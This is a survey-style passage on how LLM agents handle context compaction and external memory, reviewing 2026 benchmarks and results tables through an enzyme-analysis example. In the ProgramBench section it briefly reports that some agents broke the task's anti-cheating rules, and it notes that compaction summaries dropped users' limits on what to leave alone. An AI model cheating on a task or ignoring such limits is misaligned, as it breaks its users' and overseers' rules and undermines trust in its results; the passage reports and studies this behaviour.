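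In February, the best score at 256,000 tokens was 21.3%. Since then, MiniMax M3 has reached 49.3% in a plain agent loop, and Qwen3.8-Max has reached 65.3% even with periodic summaries. But code tools don't bring every model to the same level. With Scroll, the previous Qwen model scored 60.0% at 256,000 tokens and Kimi K2.7 scored 32.0%. Weaker models made more errors in their programs or stopped too early.

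### How much compaction loses

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of compaction more directly. They selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs, stopped one of those runs partway and asked another model to compress the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and was allowed no more actions than the original run had needed to finish. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the search and programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex the office tasks.

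After compaction, the agents finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve models that wrote the summaries. Claude Opus 5's summaries did best, at 68.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's gave 59.5%. The loss depended heavily on the type of task and the stage of the run:

| Point of compaction | Web search, with summary | Programming, with summary | Programming, with files but no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
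| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% of the run | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% of the run | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A programming agent's progress is mostly in its files, which compaction doesn't change. At the first stopping point, these agents did as well without the summary as with it. A search agent's evidence is only in its context, and the agent can lose more of it the later compaction happens.

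The summaries failed in two main ways. When they left out something important, agents repeated finished work more often, and many ran out of actions. When they distorted the state of the work, agents tended to act on a false conclusion. Of the runs that ended early in failure, 57% had a summary that presented a tentative finding as settled. In the enzyme project, for example, "six runs look like outliers" might become "removed six outliers".

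The test is probably harsher than normal use. The programming histories averaged only 2,300 tokens at the first stopping point, so their summaries had to fit in about 230 tokens. The limit on actions also leaves few chances to look up what the summary omits, and an agent that takes slightly more actions can fail without having forgotten anything.

### When compaction does little harm

With longer summaries and more time, strong agents may lose almost nothing when their history is compacted. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ran for hours on three benchmarks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs, and training small language models. The harness compacted the history when it reached a set length, which varied between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions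 per run.

The point at which the harness compacted the context made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 60% on reproducing papers when the harness compacted at 260,000 tokens or later, but only 38% at 160,000. Writing the whole old context to a file didn't improve on an ordinary summary. Leaving out the model's earlier reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score on the papers from 59% to 43% but did not hurt Opus 4.6. The tests covered few tasks, including only three papers, with two runs per setting, and the scores leave out runs that produced no valid submission.

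Salle and colleagues attribute the good scores to the design of the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes and the agent can reread most of its progress from disk. The agent can't recover instructions about how to do the work in this way. In ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds a program without seeing its code, the task includes three rules against cheating, one of which bans internet use. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one of these rules, and the tenth omitted about two. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.7 rules, compared with 0.5 for Opus 4.6's. The omissions didn't cause the first violations, because the agents that cheated had started before any compaction.

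The same pattern appeared in 44 real programming sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A scientist's instruction never to exclude a run without asking is an instruction about how to work. The harness can protect such instructions by copying the user's original words into each new context, as Chen and colleagues did in their test, but it also has to copy instructions the user gives later.

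### Letting the agent decide when to compact

A harness can let the model choose what to summarise and when, instead of compacting the context automatically at a fixed length. In a report from Nvidia, *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 90 questions about US government finances. Under a 32,000-token context limit, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% with automatic compaction and 56% when it managed its own context. The model could also retrieve the original text behind a summary, and did so after at least 19% of its compactions.

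The advantage shrank as the window grew, and it was much smaller on 22 machine-learning competitions, which needed less context. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted in only 4% of tasks, and when warned that space was running out, it usually gave an answer and stopped. Some models compacted too early. Without an instruction to wait until the window was nearly full, Kimi K3 first compacted at 29% of a 128,000-token limit. At that limit and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction.

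Devoto and colleagues used small context windows to imitate longer tasks, but this is only a rough substitute. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test of GPT-5.4 with a 32,000-token limit, in which summaries sometimes left out information and sometimes included made-up information. The agent could save data to files with ordinary programming tools, but it couldn't use them to remove the original text from the window, so it still ran out of room.

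Better handling of the context doesn't make up for the difficulty of the search itself. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of especially hard web searches, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with several methods of managing context. The best method discarded the history, started again from the question and checked the answer before submitting it. It raised accuracy by only 6.8 points, to 16.8%, although the same methods gained 14 points on the easier BrowseComp.

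### Chains of scientific tools

The tests so far used mainly office work, searches and programming. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, built 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences, such as one that calculates a molecule's three-dimensional shape. Their benchmark has 259 tasks with 1,134 questions in all. An agent succeeds at a task only if it answers every question in it correctly. The researchers sorted the tasks by the number of steps needed:

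| Model | Without tools | With tools | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 41.3% | 58.8% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 30.4% | 40.3% | 50.0% | 43.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 35.9% | 57.4% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.4% | 23.4% | 44.4% | 25.2% | 7.0% |

The last three columns are for agents with tools. The overall scores are low partly because Shen and colleagues discarded tasks that four leading models solved more than half the time. The models in the table also date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

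Crowded context windows probably had little to do with the decline, since GPT-5 made an average of only 3.4 tool calls per task, compared with dozens in LOCA-bench. Accumulated errors would be enough to explain the decline. If a 57.4% success rate over three steps reflects a constant chance of error at each step, the expected rate over eight steps is 0.574^(8/3), or 23%, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 20.3%. Longer tasks may also involve harder science.

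More tool calls didn't lead to better results. Qwen3-VL-8B made 16.6 calls per task, nearly five times as many as GPT-5, and often repeated calls that had already failed. Across 6,617 errors, the typical model responded to the error message only 33% of the time and corrected the faulty setting 7% of the time.

How often the models recovered from errors also changed during a run. Claude Sonnet 4's next action after an error was correct 40% of the time at steps 2–3, 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. These swings may be large because there were few errors at each stage. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low. For a weak model, each failed call adds another error message to the history without making the next call much more likely to work.

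### Training on verified tool sequences

Shen and colleagues tried to improve this by training models on sequences of tool calls that they had already run. They first linked tools whose inputs and outputs fit together, such as one that produces a molecular structure and one that calculates a property of that structure. They then picked paths through these links, ran the tools and had a language model write a scientific question that each sequence would answer. Some sequences included a failed call followed by a corrected one.

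After training on 11,074 sequences, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 30.1% of tasks with tools, up from 23.4%. A 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL succeeded on 23.9%. Nearly all the improvement came on longer tasks. Success on tasks of eight or more steps rose from 7.0% to 20.3%, while success on the shortest tasks rose by about one percentage point. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 19.7% to 25.2%.

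The effect of training depended on which tools it covered. Training on general tools such as web search and calendars lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 18.5%. Training on physics tools alone raised it to 28.2%, and the model also improved in chemistry and materials science. Removing the examples of corrected errors from the full training data lowered the score from 30.1% to 26.6%, but a difference of about nine tasks is weak evidence that those examples helped. Shen and colleagues reported the best-scoring version of each trained model, which tends to exaggerate gains. The training also used the same collection of tools as the test, so a laboratory with different software could see a smaller improvement.

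## Tests of external memory

External memory survives any number of compactions, but how much it helps an agent is less certain. In LOCA-bench, for example, the gains and losses from memory files could all have been due to chance. Testing each memory operation separately explains more than an overall score does.

### Seven ways to lose a detail

When the agent in the enzyme project finds the Fahrenheit error, it needs to know why it discarded the six runs. Every operation of an external memory can lose that reason:

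| Operation | How the reason can get lost |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to write | The agent saves the results of its fits but writes nothing about the discarded runs. |
| Summarising | "Discarded six runs with high activity above 60 degrees" becomes "discarded six outliers". |
| Storing | The system merges the note with one about runs that had missing values. |
| Searching | The agent searches for "Fahrenheit", a word that the note doesn't contain. |
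| Updating | The agent corrects the number of discarded runs and overwrites the reason along with it. |
| Deleting | A clean-up removes the note once the agent marks the data cleaning as finished. |
| Acting | The agent reads the full note but doesn't connect it with the unit error. |

An agent that also keeps the complete record of its run can recover from most of these losses, but it still has to search the record well and act on what it finds.

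### How memory systems are built

The simplest memory is a folder of text files. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the agent keeps one file for events and another for general lessons. After each reset, the harness puts all the lessons back into the prompt but only a one-line summary of each event. The agent can open the events file for the details, and a person can read and correct it.

Another simple design keeps a log of the entire run. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes a search tool that the agent receives after the first compaction. The tool returns every line of the log that matches a pattern, along with the lines around it. Although the log is complete, the agent has to guess the wording of what it wants to find.

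Search systems for larger stores rank their results. Keyword search, often with a formula called BM25, ranks passages higher if they contain the query's rarer words. Embedding search converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match "outlier" with "implausible run", but it has trouble distinguishing eight versions of the same fit.

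More elaborate systems rewrite information before they store it. Mem0 has a language model extract short facts and decide whether to add, update or delete entries. A-MEM writes longer notes and links related ones. StructMem and GraphRAG build a graph, so a search can go from a run to its file and from the file to the instrument. MemGPT, from 2023 and since succeeded by Letta, has layers modelled on a computer's operating system. The context window serves as working memory, external storage serves as the disk, and the agent moves text between them.

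### Questions about old conversations

Developers have mostly tested these systems on recall of conversations. LoCoMo has questions about conversations that extend over many sessions. These conversations are only about 10,000 tokens long, roughly 1% of today's largest context windows, so a current model can read an entire conversation at once. LongMemEval has 500 questions about histories of 115,000 tokens or more, including some about facts that changed and some that the agent should decline to answer.

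A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how an agent will act because, as in MRCR, the question tells the agent what to look for. An agent about to refit a curve is not asked about discarded runs, so it has to think of checking for them itself.

Vendors' own scores deserve particular caution. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, point out that a product's score reflects its prompts and tuning as well as its design. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, raised Mem0's score on LoCoMo from 59.1% to 66.7% by changing only its prompts. A vendor that tunes its own system but runs its rivals with default settings could gain a similar advantage.

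### Four kinds of remembering

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds an agent a long text piece by piece, with instructions to memorise it, and then asks questions. It tests four abilities:

- accurate retrieval, or finding particular passages
- test-time learning, such as learning from examples to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories
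- long-range understanding, such as summarising a novel
- selective forgetting, or using the newer of two contradictory facts

These are the scores out of 100 for agents based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Memory | Retrieval | Learning | Understanding | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent 128,000 tokens | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 |
| Embedding search (OpenAI's small model) | 53.8 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 15.5 |
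| HippoRAG v2 (graph) | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 |
| GraphRAG (graph) | 40.9 | 24.8 | 19.9 | 8.0 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 |
| MemGPT (layers) | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 |

Plain keyword search did better than every elaborate system except HippoRAG v2, which matched it overall. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mem0. Smaller pieces of text generally made retrieval more accurate, but to save money, the researchers gave Mem0 pieces of 4,096 tokens even on tasks where the search systems got pieces of 512.

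Search outperformed the plain context window partly because most of the texts were longer than GPT-4o-mini's window, so the model could not see the beginning. GPT-4.1-mini's million-token window allows a better comparison. With the text in its window, the model scored 41.9 on summarising novels, against 19.4 with keyword search, and 82.6 against 76.4 on questions about the order of events in a novel. But when a newer fact contradicted an older one, keyword search scored higher, 51 to 36. Search works best when a few passages contain the answer, whereas summarising a novel requires nearly all of the text.

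Every system did badly when a question, such as where a person's spouse died, combined several facts that had changed. GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 28%, with the text in its context window. The length of the text was a major cause. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 80% of these questions correctly from 6,000 tokens of facts but only 14% from 32,000. The newer facts were also false in the real world, so models may sometimes have answered from what they learned in training. All these models are much weaker than those of late 2026.

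### Finding the operation that failed

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains tests that each stress a particular memory operation. In one text, a cat called Mochi drags a toy mouse into the laundry basket after chasing a laser pointer for five minutes without a break. The memory system stored the habit and Mochi's love of chasing, but not the five-minute duration. When the researchers asked whether Mochi would drag the toy there after a six-minute chase, the agent could only say that it was very likely. A memory system could similarly lose the threshold from a laboratory's rule to reject runs shorter than five minutes.

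Other tests in MemFail spread a chain of facts across separate conversations, or ask a question that needs several of a user's preferences at once. Garg and colleagues checked by hand what happened to 364 pieces of information from all the tests. The agents used 150 correctly. The memory systems failed to retrieve 106, never stored 56 and lost an essential detail of 52. These proportions depend on the choice of tests, which the researchers deliberately made difficult.

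No design did well on everything. StructMem's graph was good at following chains of facts but very poor at collecting several separate preferences, while Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. Using a stronger language model inside the memory system helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, in part because some models wrote longer notes that cluttered the agent's context. Storing every conversation word for word avoided summary errors but made scattered facts harder to find. This approach often beat at least one of the four systems but almost never all of them.

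Deng and colleagues examined 160 wrong answers that four systems gave on existing benchmarks, and looked for the earliest operation whose correction would have led to the right answer. Mem0 tended to keep general information about a user and drop the details. It also sometimes changed an entry's date without changing its content, which could make an old fact look new. EverMemOS extracted facts well but often left the needed ones out of the ten it returned, and its agents miscounted. The researchers found no failures caused by deletion, probably because the benchmarks hardly test it; only about 1% of Mem0's changes to its store were deletions.

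Automatic diagnosis is still unreliable. GPT-5.4 identified the faulty operation in 46% of cases when it searched the system's log by keyword, and in 38% when it followed the links between operations. But even imperfect diagnoses helped guide the prompt changes that improved Mem0's LoCoMo score. The same procedure without diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7%.

### Facts that change, and facts that agents ignore

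Mishra and Mishra tested whether agents act on what they remember. In one task, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session and change the amount in a later one. Later still, the agent has to issue the revised refund. Other tasks involve computer settings and personal appointments. Agents without memory almost never succeeded. With the full history in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time on tasks where a fact had changed.

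Embedding search did much worse on those tasks, averaging 48% to 72% success depending on the model. It returned the old and new amounts together without marking which was current. A store of extracted facts, which overwrites the old value, reached 90% to 97%, and a summary that a model rewrote after each session reached 93% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model tested only on refunds, succeeded 75% of the time with search and 100% with either the fact store or the summary. Combining the fact store with search was worse than the fact store alone, because search brought back the outdated values.

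These histories were short (about 3,000 tokens per session with the full transcript), so the summaries had little to leave out. Summaries of long research runs have to omit far more.

The agent often found the right value but did not use it. The search results included the current value in 55 sessions with GPT-4.1-mini, but the agent used it in only 30 of them. The true number may be slightly higher because the automatic check sometimes missed values written in another format. In MemFail's hand-checked sample, by contrast, agents never misused information they had received. MemFail's agents answer direct questions, which is much easier than choosing an action.

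When given the full history, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the refund tasks. In the tasks it failed, it quoted the right amounts but noted that they rested only on what the customer had said, and asked for a supervisor's approval. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although a business might prefer that an agent ask for approval in such cases.

Keeping the full history was the most accurate method for changed facts but the most expensive. On the simplest refund tasks, it cost $0.00126 per session, compared with $0.00066 for the fact store and $0.00046 for no memory. When GPT-4.1-mini had to combine several facts about a customer, however, it succeeded 80% of the time with the fact store and 60% with the full history.

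### When later sessions depend on earlier ones

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 701 tasks, each divided into sessions that build on one another. An agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in the next. In other tasks it plans a group trip as more travellers join, searches the web under a growing list of conditions, or works through the lemmas of a research paper in mathematics or physics. The agent can see earlier sessions only through its memory.

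With GPT-5-mini as the agent, these were the shares of tasks completed and the average time per session:

| Memory | Shopping | Web search | Maths | Physics | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 74 s |
| Keyword search | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 107 s |
| Embedding search | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 107 s |
| GraphRAG | 0% | 4% | 23% | 60% | 90 s |
| Mem0 | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 115 s |
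| Letta | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 133 s |

No method completed any travel plan. Memory clearly helped only in web search, where searching the records by keyword raised the success rate on 221 tasks from 6% to 28%. Those records averaged 122,000 tokens, about three times as long as the ones in shopping or travel. He et al. suggest that the full history overloaded the agent's attention and kept early mistakes in its context.

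Dedicated memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta averaged 16% in maths and 33% in physics, both below the scores with the full history. These results don't support the paper's reported gains in the two subjects for such systems. With only 40 maths tasks and 20 physics tasks, the differences could also be due to chance.

He et al. conclude that agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo still use memory poorly when they have to act. But forgetting is only part of the problem. Given the full history, GPT-5-mini got 58% of individual purchases right. If its errors were independent, it would get all six purchases in a task right only 4% of the time, even if it perfectly remembered what it had bought. A travel plan involves more choices, with 30 slots to fill per person, many with conditions that depend on other travellers' plans.

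When an agent is weak, different kinds of memory can score about the same. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the travel tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, and every kind of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit for each condition a plan met. GPT-5-mini had scored 52% on a similar measure with the full history. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), a study of another memory system, doesn't treat a rival's published scores as comparable because they came from a different model and settings.

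There is fairly strong evidence that simple search can match more elaborate memory systems. In MemoryArena, embedding search had the highest average success of any method, and keyword search did as well as GraphRAG. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) likewise reports that an agent searching raw chat logs performs about as well as systems that organise the logs beforehand. Elaborate systems do better mainly when facts change or when an answer requires following links between facts.

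### Memory that waits for the question

Summarizing an agent's history requires guessing what will matter later. State-Adaptive Memory (*SAM*; Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a system developed for web research, postpones part of the decision about what to keep. When the recent history gets too long, SAM moves it to an external page and leaves a short cue in the context window. If the agent later needs information from those pages, it describes what it is looking for and picks the relevant cues. A separate memory model then rereads the original pages and writes an extract for that request.

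In the enzyme project, a cue might record only that the agent cleaned the data and discarded six runs. After finding the Fahrenheit error, the agent would still have to recognize that it should check why it had discarded them. It could then query the memory model, which would search the original record for the reason.

The memory model is a version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate cues and extracts written by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, taken from runs that ended in a correct answer. In the second stage, it wrote several extracts at each request, and the agent continued separately from each one. Extracts earned a higher reward for leading to more correct answers and for agreeing with extracts written by three larger models. The agent was not trained.

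With GLM-4.7 as the agent, SAM averaged 57.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 54.6% for a running summary and about 50% for the unmanaged history, so an ordinary summary provided most of the gain. With a smaller Qwen model, SAM averaged 48.8%, compared with 46.1% for the summary and 44.5% for the unmanaged history. Leaving out either stage of training lowered SAM's score by only 1.1 to 1.4 points. How it retrieved information seems to have mattered more. In a test on BrowseComp, the agent scored barely higher than with no memory management when it retrieved the most recent pages instead of the relevant ones, and giving it whole pages instead of extracts also lowered the score.

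### When memory makes agents worse

Many memory systems turn an agent's experience into general lessons and revise them after each task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* shows that these revisions can make an agent perform much worse. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 visual puzzles in a set. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, revising the lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

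Stronger agents that managed their own memory also ran into trouble on puzzles of this kind:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Choosing the best score after the fact exaggerates the decline that follows it. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both ended 10 points below their scores without memory, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its no-memory score.

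Rewriting existing notes caused much of the loss in accuracy. In another test with GPT-5.4, accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite its lessons, 64.0% when it could only add and delete them, and 76.6% when it kept the original records of its attempts and wrote no lessons. The lessons tended to lose the conditions under which they applied, or to merge puzzles that needed different methods. In a simulated online shop, an agent kept going to the next page of results because of one bad lesson, when it should have bought something. Deleting that lesson raised the success rate.

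GPT-5.4-mini also did better with original records than with lessons drawn from such records on household tasks in a text-based simulation. It completed 54% of the tasks without memory, 58% to 85% with lessons, and 90% with the records of earlier runs in its context window. Lessons worked best in some cases, including for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of using everyday apps. An agent that keeps collecting records will also eventually fill its context window.

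One possible compromise is to keep a link from each lesson to the run it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of the failures to a note the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. A system called WikiTrace lets the agent follow a note's links to the original run and revise the note if it is wrong. This raised success by 3.2 percentage points over the same notes without links. The rate at which the agent used memory and failed tasks it could solve without it fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Some of those failures are probably due to chance, since an agent that repeats its tasks without memory also fails some that it solved before.

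## Tests of whether agents use remembered results validly

An agent can recall a result perfectly and still use it invalidly. For example, two laboratory notebooks might each contain a result with p = 0.03, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 3% of the time. In one notebook, the researcher *preregistered* the test by fixing the outcome, sample size and stopping rule before collecting data. In the other, the researcher looked at twenty outcomes and reported the best one. The preregistered result can confirm a hypothesis, but the result picked from twenty can at most suggest one to test on new data.

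If none of the twenty effects is real and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The best of them has a 46% chance of reaching 0.03 or lower, so such a result is only slightly more surprising than heads in a coin toss.

In *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, Pan and Chen (2026) use a similar pair of notebooks to introduce SciValidityBench, which tests whether a correctly remembered result can support the decision being made ("use validity").

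### Five ways to misuse a correct record

SciValidityBench has 64 task types in six fields: machine learning, A/B testing (comparing versions of a product on real users), clinical research, bioinformatics, computer systems and causal inference. For each type, a program generates short invented histories and a list of permitted decisions. The tasks cover five mechanisms, shown here with examples from the enzyme project:

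| Mechanism | Task types | What the agent has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential ledger | 24 | Whether a result came from a planned test or a search | The agent compares twenty measures of enzyme activity and reports the one with p = 0.03 |
| Blind memory | 8 | Whether anyone saw the outcome before fixing the plan | The agent looks at the results, then writes the rule for excluding runs |
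| Construct drift | 12 | Whether figures with the same name measure the same thing | "Temperature" is in Celsius in 38 files and in Fahrenheit in ten |
| Absence algebra | 12 | Why a value is missing | A blank could mean that nobody did the run, the instrument failed, the activity was too low to detect, or it was truly zero |
| Sunk cost | 8 | Whether past effort matters to the choice | The agent has spent 100 calls on one model and must decide whether to continue with it |

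Sunk cost differs from the other mechanisms because the agent has to ignore part of the record. If two models have the same prospects, the 100 calls already used on one of them are no reason to prefer it.

The blind-memory tasks show how a single change in a history can reverse the right decision. In this pair, the researcher fixes the analysis plan at the same point but looks at the outcome at different times:

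| Position in the history | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | | Researcher sees the outcome |
| 4 | Researcher locks the plan | Researcher locks the plan |
| 6 | Researcher sees the outcome | |
| Valid use of the result | Confirmatory | Exploratory |

In history B, the researcher could have chosen the plan to suit the outcome. Neither the result nor the plan shows this, so the agent has to compare the times of two events and know why their order matters.

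### Five presentations of the same history

Pan and Chen presented each history to the models in five ways:

- *raw events*, the complete history in order
- *keyword search*, which returns up to five passages related to the decision
- an *event graph*, which has all the events, with links for their order and for the objects they share
- *flat compiled state*, a list of records to which a program has added conclusions, such as "early access" or "these two measurements are comparable"
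- *typed compiled state*, the same records and conclusions arranged as a ledger with labelled types and links

The model had to choose one of the permitted decisions. A program computed the valid choice from the history, so the scores don't depend on another language model's judgement. Refusals and malformed answers counted as wrong. With ten histories for each of the 64 task types, the shares of valid decisions were:

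| Model | Raw events | Keyword search | Event graph | Flat compiled | Typed compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8% | 80.2% | 79.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.6% | 58.6% | 56.6% | 69.2% | 67.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 48.0% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

The typed compiled state beat the event graph by 9.2 to 18.8 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for each model.

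Length can't explain the failures, because the 640 histories contain only 1,920 events, an average of three each, and the typical input was between 439 and 1,344 tokens long. With so few events, a search for five passages must usually have returned nearly all of them. The similar scores for keyword search and raw events are therefore weak evidence of whether search would help in a long project.

Given the raw events, all four models got only about half of the blind-memory tasks right, even though they had to compare just a few events. With compiled state, Qwen and Gemma got all of these tasks right. Qwen also went from 75% to 100% on both the inferential-ledger and construct-drift tasks. But its score on the sunk-cost tasks fell from 100% with raw events to 85% with the typed state, and Gemma's fell from 75% to 59%. A clearer record of past effort may have made that effort harder for the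 models to ignore.

### Damaging and repairing the record

A model can make the right decision without using the relevant information, for example by always answering "exploratory". Pan and Chen tested for this by changing one fact in a history and checking whether the decision changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. With flat compiled state, Qwen responded correctly in every pair and Gemma in 91%, but Mistral in only 56% and Phi in 44%. So some of the weaker models' valid decisions were probably lucky.

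In a second check, the researchers damaged the compiled state and then repaired it. For example, they might remove the link between the locked plan and the time someone first saw the outcome. Restoring that link should help a model that relies on it. For comparison, they left the damage in place and made the same kind of edit to an irrelevant part of the record. If both edits help equally, the model is reacting to a change in the text rather than to the restored information.

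The exact repair scored 27 points higher than the irrelevant edit for Qwen, 33 for Gemma and 15 for Mistral. The two scored the same for Phi. Results also varied by mechanism, with Qwen's advantage at 83 points on missing values but zero on the inferential-ledger tasks, even though compiled state had helped it greatly on those. The damaged records may still have contained enough clues for the model to answer correctly.

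### How much the hand-written rules do

Compiled state makes the task much easier because hand-written rules have already done part of the reasoning. In the blind-memory tasks, a program compares the times and writes "early access", and the model only has to conclude that early access rules out a confirmatory analysis. The model receives exactly the information that the scoring program uses to determine the answer. In 22 of the 64 task types, a value in the compiled state matched one of the permitted decisions word for word. Without those task types, compiled state scored 8 to 15 points higher than the event graph.

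To better measure what the added conclusions contribute, Pan and Chen also gave the models the underlying facts without the conclusions, padded to the length of the flat compiled state. Typed compiled state beat these padded facts by 19 to 25 points across the models. Flat compiled state beat them by 19 points with Qwen and Mistral, but scored about the same with Gemma and 30 points lower with Phi. So the conclusions can help a great deal, but some models are very sensitive to how they are presented.

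The four models are small and old, but typed compiled state helped two newer commercial models even more. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 scored 47 to 49 points higher with it than with the event graph. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, they made valid decisions at most 53% of the time with the event graph, far less often than the much weaker Qwen3-14B. It would be surprising if they reasoned worse about three events. The histories may not state the rules clearly enough to show which decision the benchmark considers valid, or the scorer may have rejected the form of some answers. The large gain is therefore weak evidence that newer models lack scientific judgement.

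Writing such rules for a real laboratory would also be hard. Someone would have to anticipate each kind of decision and record every event in a form the program can read. The rule for the enzyme project would have to connect a change in temperature units to an earlier decision about outliers.

### Memories that new evidence makes obsolete

The Fahrenheit error undermines the reason for discarding the six runs, although its description doesn't mention them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 indirect conflicts of this kind, drawn from everyday life and placed in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. Nothing in the later message contradicts the earlier one, but an assistant should stop recommending cycling.

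In half of the conflicts, old and new evidence concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the others, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact affects another. Each conflict comes with three questions. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested:

| Type of question | Example | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
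| Assumes the old belief | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new situation without mentioning it | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2%, while GPT-5.4's was 15.7%. The enzyme project is most like the bottom right of the table, because nobody asks the agent whether the six runs are still outliers.

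The questions that assume the old belief may exaggerate the problem, since a model that goes along with the user may still have noticed the change. Some of the conflicts are debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland mentions finding a scorpion driven indoors by dry heat, and the model is supposed to infer that the user has moved. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are also a generation behind the leading models of December 2026.

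LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the new evidence for 68% of the questions that depended on the new situation. Even when it retrieved that evidence, 79% of its answers were wrong. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the old entry but judged that the entry needed updating only 3.3% of the time.

Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMem, which assesses how new evidence affects old memories when it stores that evidence. It keeps each affected memory, replaces it, marks it as outdated, or records that the current state is unknown. It also checks related topics, so a new injury can trigger a check of a memory about commuting. With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. But on questions that depended on the new situation without mentioning it, CUPMem scored only 32% for changes to the same fact and 43% for changes to a related one,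 below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system.

Marking outdated information matters even when a correction is explicit. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. Replacing an irrelevant statement with an outdated version of the answer reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 45% and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 88%. Every wrong answer was the outdated one. However, the statements came from MemoryAgentBench, so knowledge from training may again have misled the models.

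### When the old value still matters

Deleting outdated information can cause a different problem in science, because an agent may need an old setting to interpret an old result. *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents* (Milosevic, 2026) tested memory on invented conversations about cancer research. In one of them, the significance threshold changes from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.001. The agent needs the latest value for its next test and the earlier ones to understand why the researcher accepted a result at the start of the project.

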